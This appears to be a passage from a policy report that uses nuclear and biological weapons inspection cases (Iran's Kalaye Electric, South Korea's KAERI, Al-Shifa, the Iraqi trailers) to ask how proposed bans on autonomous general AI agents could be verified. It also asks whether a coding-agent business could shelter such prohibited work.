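Most members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and have signed safeguards agreements with the IAEA. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors test a state's declarations by measuring its nuclear material, checking the layout of its facilities and keeping them under surveillance. This gives inspectors a running material balance, whereas at Al Hakam UNSCOM had to reconstruct the balance for growth medium years later. But the system was designed around declared sites and, as Baker notes, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the rules. States that accept the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to their safeguards agreements,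 declare more of their nuclear research and some buildings that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit suspect places more easily and take environmental samples there, wiping surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium that a laboratory can identify.

An unreported experiment with nuclear material breaches a safeguards agreement whatever its purpose. Inspectors in Iran and South Korea could therefore find a breach without proving that anyone wanted a bomb. Under the BWC, by contrast, whether the work is legal depends on its purpose.

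### Kalaye Electric

The Kalaye Electric Company belonged to Iran's atomic energy organisation. According to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, its workshop was in Tehran, but it was apparently registered as a watchmaker in Ab-Ali, about 30 kilometres to the east. *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, also mentions the watch factory. Neither account describes any watchmaking, so the civilian business may have existed only on paper.

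From 1997 to 2002 Kalaye was Iran's main site for assembling and testing centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to enrich it, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, fuel for most power stations contains 3 to 5 per cent, and material for weapons usually contains about 90 per cent.

Inspectors became interested in Kalaye because of Natanz, where the press reported in August 2002 that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility. When IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei visited in February 2003, Iran declared two enrichment plants there. The agency then raised published claims that enrichment work had also taken place at Kalaye.

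The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), dated 6 June, describes the first exchanges. The agency's reports of 26 August and 10 November have the same title and cover the rest of the year.

| 2003 | The inspectors | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| February | Asked to visit the workshop and take samples | Said that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never used nuclear material, and declined |
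| March | Saw part of the site | Kept one building closed, saying that it was a store and that no keys were available |
| May | Saw the whole workshop and asked again to take samples | Agreed only to consider sampling |
| July | Repeated the request | Was still unwilling |
| August | Took samples and noticed considerable changes to the premises | Said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory |
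| September | Reported enriched-uranium particles that did not match Iran's declared material | Blamed contamination from imported centrifuge parts |
| October | Pressed for an explanation before a deadline at the end of the month | Admitted testing centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye |

Iran had a legal argument for the delay. The IAEA acknowledged that an ordinary safeguards agreement does not require a state to declare a workshop that makes centrifuge parts without using nuclear material. Iran added that it would have to allow visits and sampling there only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet signed. The agency could only appeal to Iran's stated policy of openness, and it took about six months to get its samples.

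Iran used some of that time to alter the building. According to the Los Angeles Times, inspectors returning in August found walls removed and much of the complex freshly painted. Some officials suspected concealment, while Iran called the work normal renovation. The IAEA warned in its August report that the changes might make the samples less accurate. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched uranium and of highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235.

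#### The missing gas

Iran had also imported about a tonne of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, in 1991 without reporting it. The supplier country confirmed the shipment only after repeated enquiries, and Iran then acknowledged it. When inspectors examined the containers in March 2003, one was lighter than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves and later added that the store became very hot in summer.

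The agency's experts also doubted Iran's claim that it had developed its centrifuges from published research and computer simulations alone. In the summer they concluded that nobody could have reached the level seen at Natanz without testing machines with uranium gas. They knew from other countries' programmes how centrifuge development normally goes, much as animal feed specialists would have known what a feed plant needs.

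On 16 October Hassan Rohani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, promised ElBaradei full disclosure. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye. Officials then explained that the tests had used the missing 1.9 kilograms, and that Iran had blamed the valves to conceal this. They said the tests had enriched the uranium to only 1.2 per cent. The man who had run the work had no detailed technical reports, but he showed the inspectors his personal notebooks.

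At the beginning of October, Iran told the inspectors that it had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. At the end of the month it showed them the machines, which it had been storing elsewhere in Tehran.

#### Where the particles came from

The highly enriched particles suggested that Iran might have enriched uranium far beyond 1.2 per cent. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts bought abroad, which contradicted its earlier statement that the programme was home-grown and forced it to correct its account.

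At first, the explanation did not seem to fit all the evidence. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2004) noted that particles enriched to 36 per cent came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye, while the imported parts carried only negligible traces of such material. But in 2005, according to Iran Watch, the agency found that contaminated imports probably did account for the highly enriched particles. The samples had shown that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but their most alarming interpretation was probably wrong.

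Samples from the building where Iran had stored the gas containers might also have misled inspectors who relied on them alone. The samples contained particles of uranium hexafluoride, as one would expect if Iran's false story about a leak were true. The IAEA still considered the story technically implausible, and by then Iran had withdrawn it. The agency asked Iran how the particles had got there.

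### The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon is a real research centre with a large civilian programme. In the 1990s its scientists developed a laser technique for separating isotopes. They used it on gadolinium, thallium and ytterbium, none of which is nuclear material. In early 2000 a group also used it on uranium.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the experiments produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. South Korea said that some 14 scientists took part and that only KAERI's president had authorised the work. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) puts the number of researchers at four or five, but it was written two months before the IAEA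 published its findings. It also notes that making enough material for a weapon would have required much larger equipment.

The civilian project at KAERI fully explained the lasers, the staff and the laboratory. Only the uranium was out of place, and the scientists needed very little of it. Inspectors therefore had less to question than at Al Hakam, where a supposed feed factory had its own air defences.

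The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, around the time it was trying to get into Kalaye. South Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol came into force on 19 February 2004, and inspectors visited the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It also continued to say that the laser programme used no nuclear material. It disclosed the uranium experiments in that declaration, on 23 August.

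#### An older experiment

South Korean scientists had also separated a small amount of plutonium, another material usable in weapons, at a research reactor in Seoul in 1982. The reactor was already under safeguards, and inspectors knew that it had received a small fuel assembly. South Korea's inventory for 31 May 1982 listed the assembly as still in the reactor, although the scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983, South Korea reported that it had discarded the assembly unused.

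The false entries went unchallenged until November 1997, when the IAEA found two particles of uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's shielded cells. Sampling in such cells was fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution. It raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Further results confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment on 31 March 2004.

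#### Did the government know?

South Korea said that its government had not known about any of these experiments and had learned of the uranium work only in June 2004. According to Kang and colleagues, KAERI told the science ministry then because it expected the new inspections to reveal the experiments. They accept that the ministry had not known, but take this as a sign of poor regulation. KAERI seems to have thought that it could hide such a small quantity.

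The claim is plausible, though the IAEA's report records it without confirming it. A ministry that relies on an institute for technical advice may sincerely repeat its claims, as local Soviet officials could repeat what Biopreparat told them. But South Korea had refused the agency's visits and assured it that no nuclear material was involved, so someone in government should at least have checked. The country had also tried to obtain a nuclear weapons capability in the 1970s, until the United States intervened.

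### How the IAEA Board treated the two cases

The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, considered South Korea's undeclared experiments on 26 November 2004. The Board called the failure to report them "of serious concern," according to the chair's conclusion (IAEA, 2004). It also noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation.

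A year earlier the Board had strongly deplored Iran's breaches and warned that it would consider all its options if further serious failures came to light. In December 2006 the UN Security Council put Kalaye Electric on its sanctions list. The company came off the list in October 2023 and returned to it in September 2025.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea received "what amounted to a free pass." It reports that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei not to disclose the enrichment to the Board. It also quotes the American nuclear analyst David Albright, who said of the near-bomb-grade result that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons."

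The criticism is partly justified. The highest enrichment in South Korea was far above the 1.2 per cent that Iran admitted to, and in November 2003 the IAEA had no evidence linking Iran's undeclared work to a weapons programme either. South Korea had also made false statements and refused visits. But Iran's programme was much larger. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and was building a plant for more than 50,000 of them, whereas the South Korean experiments had produced a fraction of a gram. The difference in treatment probably reflected both this and South Korea's friendlier relations with the governments on the Board.

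### Traces and declarations

Physical traces did much to expose the work at Kalaye, while the uranium experiments at KAERI came out because South Korea had a new duty to declare. But traces also exposed the South Korean plutonium experiment, and Iran's admission followed a deadline set by the Board.

Traces matter because most people with something to hide will clean up before inspectors arrive. Biopreparat's staff disinfected Obolensk, and the Iraqis cleaned their weapons sites. Both could then offer peaceful explanations for the equipment that remained. Uranium particles are much harder to remove, and their isotopes show whether someone has enriched the material. In Seoul, the scientists dismantled their equipment in 1984, and inspectors still found particles 13 years later. Samples also confirmed that the separation had taken place no later than 1982, so inspectors could use sampling to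 check the confession as well as to prompt it.

Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, describes a more drastic clean-up at Lavisan-Shian, an Iranian defence ministry site in Tehran. Iran bulldozed the site before inspectors could visit and said the ministry had returned the land to the city after a dispute. The inspectors then found uranium particles in samples from vacuum equipment that had been stored there.

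Samples can also reveal false records. Iran had used some of its uranium in secret experiments and reported it to the IAEA as lost in processing. Such losses are normal, so the reported amounts added up. In July 2003, laboratory analysis of waste found a uranium compound that Iran said it had never made. Iran admitted the experiments the next month.

Inspectors can learn much less about quantity from a trace. South Korea said it had produced about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s. It had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. The IAEA could check the remaining metal and the records, but it could not confirm how much the laboratories had made.

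Declarations are weaker evidence because a government can falsify them. Iran said its letter of October 2003 covered the full scope of its nuclear activities. The letter omitted drawings Iran had received in 1994 for the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge, and the work a private company in Tehran had done on the design under a contract with Iran's atomic energy organisation. The IAEA came to suspect the omission through interviews with former officials and inquiries in other countries. Iran admitted it in January 2004 and said it had left the work out because of time pressure. The agency found this hard to believe because Iran had moved the P-2 equipment only months earlier to the same company that was hiding Kalaye's centrifuges.

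Even South Korea's declaration was incomplete. It omitted some of the uranium metal production, which inspectors discovered on their own, and an enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981, which South Korea described only after the agency asked about published information.

Declarations can still be useful against a dishonest government, because they commit it to a detailed account that inspectors can compare with samples, purchases and interviews. They are more useful when the government is honest but one of its institutes is not, because the ministry has to question its own scientists to complete the declaration, and the scientists must then decide whether to lie to their superiors as well. This seems to have worked in South Korea, though Kang and colleagues' explanation suggests that the scientists were at least as worried about what inspectors' samples would reveal as about the declaration.

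Baker finds no known major failure of nuclear safeguards in countries with an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but it is based on at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and a programme that inspectors missed entirely would not appear in the record.

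## Civilian sites accused of weapons work on weak evidence

Cases like Al Hakam give governments reason to look harder at feed plants, drug factories and vaccine laboratories, most of which do what their owners say. In the 1990s the United States bombed at least two factories on evidence that later inquiry did not support, and in 2003 it mistook two trailers for mobile weapons laboratories. Soviet officials had earlier suspected American companies and universities on even less evidence.

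### The infant-formula plant at Abu Ghraib

During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed a plant at Abu Ghraib, on the western outskirts of Baghdad. Iraq said the plant made infant formula, and the United States said it made biological weapons. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave the American reasons in a declassified position paper written on 6 February 1991, *Biological Warfare (BW) Association of Abu Ghurayb "Infant Formula" Plant* (1996). The agency cited barbed wire, guard towers and camouflage that the Iraqis began to put up in December 1990, as well as reports of fifteen fermenters and of fine air filters like those at Salman Pak. It believed the plant had made no formula since its completion in 1982, although the Iraqis kept it in mint condition. Even so, it classed the plant as "suspect", not "confirmed".

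These were reasonable grounds for suspicion, since Al Hakam also had a fence, guard towers and khaki paint. But the paper does not consider how many ordinary Iraqi state factories had the same features just before a war. It argues that Iraq could have made an innocent plant look obviously civilian, which assumes that Iraq trusted the coalition to spare civilian plants.

In a second paper, dated 22 March 1991, the DIA listed laboratories, large processing tanks, driers, packaging lines and cold stores, all of which a formula factory could use. The declassified text no longer mentions fermenters or special filters. By then the agency had concluded that the plant had never made biological agents and that Iraq was probably keeping it as a back-up. A back-up role is very hard to disprove, because an idle back-up weapons plant looks the same as an idle formula plant.

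Iraq damaged its own case by filming the bombed plant with tins of Nestlé formula on display. Nestlé denied any connection with Iraq, as the DIA pointed out when it reissued its first paper. The film showed that Iraq was willing to stage evidence, but its claim about the plant could still have been true. Rampton, writing for an advocacy site, reports that the critic Mark Crispin Miller concluded that Iraq's propaganda was clumsy but its account of the plant was correct.

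The US Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure* (2000) acknowledges that UNSCOM never confirmed any biological agents at the "Baby Milk Factory". The Herald-Standard's *UN weapons inspectors revisit baby milk factory* reports that American aircraft bombed the plant again in 1998 and that UN inspectors returned in December 2002.

It is unclear how much the bombing harmed civilians. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), a partisan outlet, quotes a Save the Children official who said the bombing was one cause of a formula shortage that had pushed the price of a can as high as $80. If the DIA was right that the plant had never produced formula, the bombing cannot have reduced supplies, although it removed a plant that could have added to them later.

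#### Old addresses

The coalition also missed the main weapons plant, Al Hakam. In April 1988 the DIA had listed the formula plant and fifteen other sites as possible parts of Iraq's biological programme. Its list of March 1991, which omitted Al Hakam, had narrowed to the formula plant and four "confirmed" sites: Salman Pak, Taji, Latifiyah and a vaccine plant at Abu Ghraib.

Three of the four confirmed sites were linked to equipment for Al Hakam. Iraq had taken machines from Taji, and it had told a manufacturer that new fermenters would go to Latifiyah. According to the UN (2005), the veterinary laboratory that lost its vaccine line to Al Hakam was at Abu Ghraib. American analysts seem to have followed real equipment to its former locations, or to where Iraq said it would go. They were also still unsure which building was the vaccine plant. GulfLINK's *RII-1589, Abu Ghurayb Vaccine Plant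 (CENTAF RFI-918)* (1996), a message written two days after the air raids began, records that analysts had ruled out one site and identified another.

Resemblance to a known weapons site misled analysts about military buildings too. Salman Pak had refrigerated bunkers of an unusual design, and analysts found 19 more in ammunition depots around Baghdad. The coalition destroyed or badly damaged 19 of the 21 bunkers. The US Intelligence Community later concluded that none had held biological weapons during the bombing. It also noted that they had far more room than such weapons would have needed and would have suited any heat-sensitive munitions.

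### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, in response to the bombing of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. According to JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order* (2009), the Clinton administration alleged that Osama bin Laden had financed the plant and that it was involved in making chemical weapons.

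The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent collected near the factory. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. The Independent quotes an official who said "with high confidence" that the plant produced the chemical, and that the chemical had no use except in making VX. He added that his government had seen no commercial products from the factory, that Sudanese soldiers patrolled its perimeter, and that it belonged to a larger suspect organisation. The newspaper reports that a reputable independent organisation had tested the soil. Human Rights Watch mentions that the American case also included intercepted communications.

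Much of this account began to weaken once journalists reached the site. The Independent found that Sudan's military industry did not own the factory. ZNetwork's *The 25th anniversary of a shameful act of US state terrorism*, an advocacy article, describes a business that had opened little more than a year earlier and employed over 300 people making human and veterinary medicines. Kroll Associates, a security firm, examined the factory as part of the case its owner, Salah Idris, was assembling. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), it found no secret activity and no more security than at any chemical plant. Kroll's findings served Idris's interests, but an outside inspector could have checked most of them.

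The international body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty also contradicted the claim that EMPTA had no other use, according to a New York Times report relayed by the World Socialist Web Site. If EMPTA has lawful uses, finding it near a factory is weaker evidence of weapons work, even if the laboratory identified it correctly.

Nobody outside the American government could check whether it had. *Analytical credibility*, a chemistry magazine article (Rouhi, 1999), reports that the agent collected the soil two months before the attack and that the laboratory analysed it a month later. Officials released little else, so other chemists could not judge whether the laboratory had made a mistake, whether the soil really came from beside the factory, or how the chemical had got there. Even a sound result would have shown only that EMPTA was in the ground nearby. At Kalaye, where inspectors took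 their own samples, tracing the particles still took about two years.

The United States rejected Sudan's request for a Security Council investigation and would not let an independent laboratory analyse its evidence. It may have wanted to protect its agent, which would be a good reason to withhold details of how he worked but not to oppose an investigation of the ruins, since UN inspectors could have taken fresh samples without learning any American secrets. American officials still stood by the soil sample six months after the attack.

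The owners of the El-Shifa factory sued the United States for $50 million, but the American courts did not decide whether the factory had been used for weapons work. The International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America* quotes one ruling that the president's judgment was immune from suit "whether inaccurate or not". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2009 because it considered the attack a political question outside its authority, so the owners never got to challenge the soil analysis in court.

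ZNetwork says that the missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven others at Al-Shifa, which it calls the largest pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The public evidence that the factory made material for chemical weapons is very weak, and the attack destroyed the place where inspectors could most easily have tested the claim.

### The trailers in northern Iraq

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq could make biological agents in vehicles and so evade inspectors. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* discusses the main source, an Iraqi chemical engineer. He said that there were seven mobile units, that three had begun production, and that a project to build seed-purification plants was their cover.

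The seed project was real, and Iraq built ten plants between 1994 and 1997 to sort seed and treat it with fungicide. Many of the project's engineers had also designed the feed lines at Al Hakam, so the story linked a real civilian project to people who had worked on a cover facility. Rehab Taha had also discussed mobile production with a senior official in 1987, but rejected it in favour of the approach that led to Al Hakam. The engineer had enough access to describe real people and places, but the Iraq Survey Group came to doubt his reliability, especially his account of where he had worked after 1995.

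The group's investigators questioned more than 60 people, and all denied that the mobile units existed. Some were evasive, and guilty people would also have denied it, so the buildings were better evidence. The engineer had described vehicle entrances at the ends of a warehouse at one seed plant, but investigators found continuous metal sheeting there, and walls outside that would have blocked a lorry. At another plant, the doorways were too low for the trailers he had described. Looters had destroyed a third site, which is partly why the group said it could not confirm the mobile programme rather than that it had disproved it.

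In April and May 2003, coalition forces in northern Iraq found two trailers carrying tanks and pipework. A military team examined the first and judged that it might be part of a mobile weapons system. Staff of the Al Kindi company in Mosul then suggested that the trailers made hydrogen, and a second team concluded that the equipment might suit either purpose.

The Iraq Survey Group had fermentation specialists compare the trailer's main vessel with eleven essential features of a fermenter, and they found that it had none. Samples from the equipment contained no biological weapons organisms and no protein. Contracts and test reports showed that Al Kindi had built the trailers to supply hydrogen for the weather balloons of Republican Guard artillery units. The papers included complaints from the artillery that the equipment was too bulky and not rugged enough, which a forger would have had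 little reason to invent. Al Kindi had also listed a hydrogen production station in its December 2002 declaration to UNMOVIC. The group concluded that the trailers were "almost certainly" for hydrogen.

The trailers were found after the invasion, so they did not help to cause it, but the belief that Iraq had mobile laboratories was a key part of the pre-war assessment that it still had banned weapons. The later commission on American intelligence found that the assessments of Iraq's biological, chemical and nuclear work were "all wrong". Its report is available from the US government's publishing office. Governments had several reasons for the war, so nobody can say how much of its harm to attribute to this one claim.

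### American industry as seen from Moscow

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme on 25 November 1969. According to Zilinskas, the United States then destroyed its agents and munitions while American and foreign journalists watched. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons laboratories that the government was handing over to cancer researchers. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, observed that the conversion had hardly begun and the visitors saw the building much as the army had left it.

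Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon could explain the closures by claiming that the US Army had moved its weapons projects to universities and to biotechnology and chemical companies. Zilinskas cites no evidence for this claim. Visits could not have disproved it, because believers could take an empty army laboratory as a sign that the work had moved and an ordinary-looking company as a sign of good cover. The few officials who knew about Biopreparat may have found the claim easier to believe because it resembled what the Soviet Union was doing.

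Suspicion of American industry was also useful to people who wanted a Soviet programme, and it fitted what the KGB told recruits about American cheating. Zilinskas notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win money for projects they favoured. The Soviet leadership had other motives. A 1967 decree had already ordered preparations in response to the American programme, which did exist at the time, and Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern biology. Still, the suspicion gave Soviet scientists a defensive reason for breaking a treaty for some twenty years. According to Zilinskas, the same story still circulates under Putin.

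### How many suspects would be guilty?

The Iraq Survey Group's visit to a drug factory at Samarra shows how an ordinary plant can arouse suspicion. The staff were reluctant to let the investigators into one hall, which held vessels that Iraq had never declared to the UN. The investigators judged that the staff had the skills to make biological agents and could have adapted some of the factory's tanks within a month. But they found no sign that anyone had done so, and the largest tanks suited the factory's declared work.

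An invented example shows why such findings mislead people. Suppose a country has 1,000 dual-use plants, of which 2 are covers for weapons work, and an inspection test flags 90 per cent of covers and 5 per cent of legitimate plants. On average, it flags 1.8 covers (0.90 × 2) and 49.9 legitimate plants (0.05 × 998), so a flagged plant has only about a 3.5 per cent chance of being a cover (1.8 ÷ 51.7).

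Even a test that catches nine covers in ten can produce mostly false alarms, because honest plants are so common that a small error rate flags many of them. A flag raises the chance that a plant is a cover from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 29, which is enough to start an inquiry but far from proof. Inspectors could visit all 52 flagged plants at modest cost and reach nearly every cover, whereas bombing the plants would destroy about 50 honest businesses.

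A second test of the same accuracy changes the result considerably if its errors are independent of the first test's, meaning that a legitimate plant that failed the first test is no more likely than other legitimate plants to fail the second.

| Tests failed | Covers flagged | Honest plants flagged | Chance that a flagged plant is a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Two | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
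| Three | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

It is hard to find a second test that is independent of the first. If both respond to the same innocent feature, the second may wrongly flag half of the honest plants that failed the first. About 25 honest plants would still be flagged, and the chance that a flagged plant is a cover would rise only to 6 per cent. The guard towers and camouflage at Abu Ghraib may have had the same innocent cause, since a military government preparing for war could put both around an ordinary factory. UNSCOM had better evidence on Al Hakam, because its figures for growth medium and the false end-user certificate came from different records and could hardly share an innocent cause.

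Inspectors who act only when a plant fails every test also miss more covers as they add tests. They miss 10 per cent with one test, 19 per cent with two and 27 per cent with three.

The proportion of plants that are covers to begin with matters as much as the test. If 4 of 16 plants were covers, a plant flagged by the same single test would have an 86 per cent chance of being one. Iraq in 1991 may have been closer to this case than to the first, since it did have a secret programme. But if an analyst short-lists a plant because of its guard towers, the towers cannot be counted again as evidence against it.

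## Could a coding-assistant business shelter work on autonomous agents?

As of early October 2026, no law in force bans autonomous general agents, which are AI systems that pursue long tasks across many domains without step-by-step human direction. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some AI systems, but Aguirre objects in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that it does not prohibit human-level general AI. Companies can work on such agents openly. They would have reason to hide the work behind a lawful business only if proposed rules took effect, and whether they could do so would depend much on how those rules were worded.

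The most likely cover would be a business that sells coding agents, which are AI products that plan, write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. Unlike Al Hakam's pesticide, which barely worked, coding agents work and customers pay for them. The companies that make them also have the staff and computers that a project on general agents would need.

### What the proposals would forbid

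Aguirre argues that the most serious risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality (a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (expert-level performance). He would make the developers of such systems liable for any harm, whether or not they were at fault. He also wants governments to regulate each system according to how many of these properties it has.

| The system is strong in | What its developer would need |
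|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing |
| One | Possibly an approved safety case before release |
| Two | Registration before training, then a safety case and independent audits before release |
| All three | Government approval before training, then guaranteed limits on risk and a permanent off switch before release |
| Any model above the computing caps | Prohibited until governments agree to lift the caps |

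The caps are 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model. FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform. Only the last row is an outright ban, but few developers could give the guarantees in the row above it today.

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. Its conditions include a ban on AIs that improve other AIs and a limit on how generally capable a system may become. Aguirre, who also supports this plan, notes that it relies on categorical prohibitions and would put all frontier development under one international body.

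In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and his colleagues proposed a different kind of system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own and take no actions. The proposal is a research programme, not a draft law, but a rule based on it would ban coding agents along with general agents, since both take actions.

The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used to train AI models and restrict research into better training methods. Companies could keep running their existing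 models. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would stay lawful if it did not advance general abilities. MIRI admits that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

Under the draft, unlike under the BWC, legality does not depend on purpose. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume it is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, and the developer could not use a lawful product as a defence.

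### The parts of a coding agent

A general agent needs nearly everything that a coding agent needs. The differences are mostly additions.

| Part | In a coding agent | In an autonomous general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A large model trained on text and code | The same |
| Training environments | Software tasks that a program can score | More: tasks from other fields, some of which need a different kind of scoring |
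| Harness | Access to files, commands and memory | More: extra tools and accounts, and fewer stops for approval |
| Serving computers | Chips that run the model for customers | The same, though longer tasks use more computing |
| Staff | AI researchers and software engineers | The same, with some specialists from other fields |
| Internal use | Agents that work on the company's own code | More: agents that also plan and manage work |

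An inspector can learn almost nothing from the base model, because the leading coding products run on general models. Aguirre counted even OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as strong in generality, though not in autonomy. He concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

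Coding agents and general agents differ most in their training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A model learns these tasks by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Coding suits this method because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. A general agent would also need to practice tasks such as negotiating a purchase or planning a project, where success is harder to score. Heavy spending on training for such tasks would suggest that a company wanted to build more than a coding agent.

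The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A coding agent can already open files, type commands and read the results, and much office work consists of the same actions. The harness also controls how often the agent stops for a person's approval. The maker can change this setting without retraining the model, so inspectors would learn little from finding that the agent is set to ask for approval.

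The computers overlap too. Daley points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. According to Scher and colleagues, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, at least with the methods of 2025. A company that only runs a finished model for customers could do without these connections, but one that also develops its own models has a lawful reason to own them.

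Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to advancing the most capable models. He calls companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "high-risk organizations" because they have the expertise and resources for banned research. The MIRI treaty would still let these companies sell access to existing models, so some of those people might keep their jobs.

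None of these overlaps is evidence against a particular company, because every honest maker of coding agents would show them too.

### How close the products have come

Reports from 2026 suggest that the gap between coding agents and general agents is narrowing, though most of the figures come from companies with a product to sell.

One example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software. Its developers say the port took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with one engineer supervising. This shows that agents can do a long job with little human labour. But a port is easier to check than most office tasks, because the old program defines what the new one should do and the agents can keep comparing their work with it.

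Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once inside the company. An inspector who found thousands of agents running day and night at an ordinary AI company would therefore have little reason to be suspicious, because the company's lawful work already looks like that. The figure alone does not show how long each agent works or how often a person steps in.

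In September 2026 Anthropic also claimed that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and the figure needs outside confirmation because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the figure is even roughly right, Anthropic already uses its coding agent for much of what *A Narrow Path* would forbid, since the research improves AI. The think tank IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but says the risks of this automation and its effect on the pace of AI are less well understood.

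Anthropic has also extended its coding product beyond software with Cowork, which does general office work such as handling files and documents. Customers can buy Cowork openly, so it is not a hidden programme, but it broadens the company's lawful business, which can then explain more kinds of training. For example, a company would have to justify teaching its model to do accounts if it sold only a programming tool, but not if it sold an office assistant.

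### Four ways to write the rule

Inspectors can only enforce a rule that is specific enough to check. IFP similarly complains that calls to "pace" AI are vague and could cover many different policies. A rule on autonomous agents could limit what companies deploy, what they train models to do, what the models can do, or how much computing goes into them. How much shelter a coding business offered would depend on which of these the rule limited.

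#### Deployed autonomy

The simplest rule would require a person to approve an agent's important actions. Scientists at the 2024 International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a similar limit, under which no AI system could improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It is still unclear what would count as meaningful approval. An engineer supervised the Bun port, but one person can hardly have examined every step of about 50 workflows.

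Many coding agents would themselves break a strict version of this rule, so they could not serve as cover. They would probably also count as strongly autonomous under Aguirre's test, which covers any system that performs many-step tasks of real consequence without significant oversight, or that "can easily be made to" do so. The best of them are also general and work at expert level in at least some tasks, so they would need government approval before training, and officials would examine the product itself.

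A company might then argue that its product is narrow enough for the safe harbour Aguirre proposes, which applies ordinary liability instead of the stricter kind to systems with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. Although programming is a single trade, an agent that can write and run any program can do much of what people do with computers. If regulators accepted the company's argument, they would themselves be making the coding business a cover for work on autonomous agents.

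Internal use is the other weak point. A rule about products on sale would not apply to agents that a company runs only internally, so work on them would be lawful and need no cover. If the rule applied to internal use but exempted product testing, the company could describe almost any internal agent as a test. Some of these descriptions would be true, since software companies do test products on their own work.

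#### Training for autonomy

A rule could instead ban training models to pursue long tasks without help. Coding agents would also break this rule, because developers train them this way. Lawmakers who wanted to keep coding agents legal would have to exempt training for software work, and that exemption would be the best shelter for a hidden project.

Inspectors might find a training environment in which an agent must discover why a company's accounts do not balance. The agent writes a short program, searches the records and reports the error. The company could call this programming practice and an inspector could call it training for general office work, and both would be right. The exception that Scher and colleagues propose for specific applications would have the same problem. A coding agent has a specific application, but training that makes it a better programmer may also make it better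 at planning and correcting mistakes in general.

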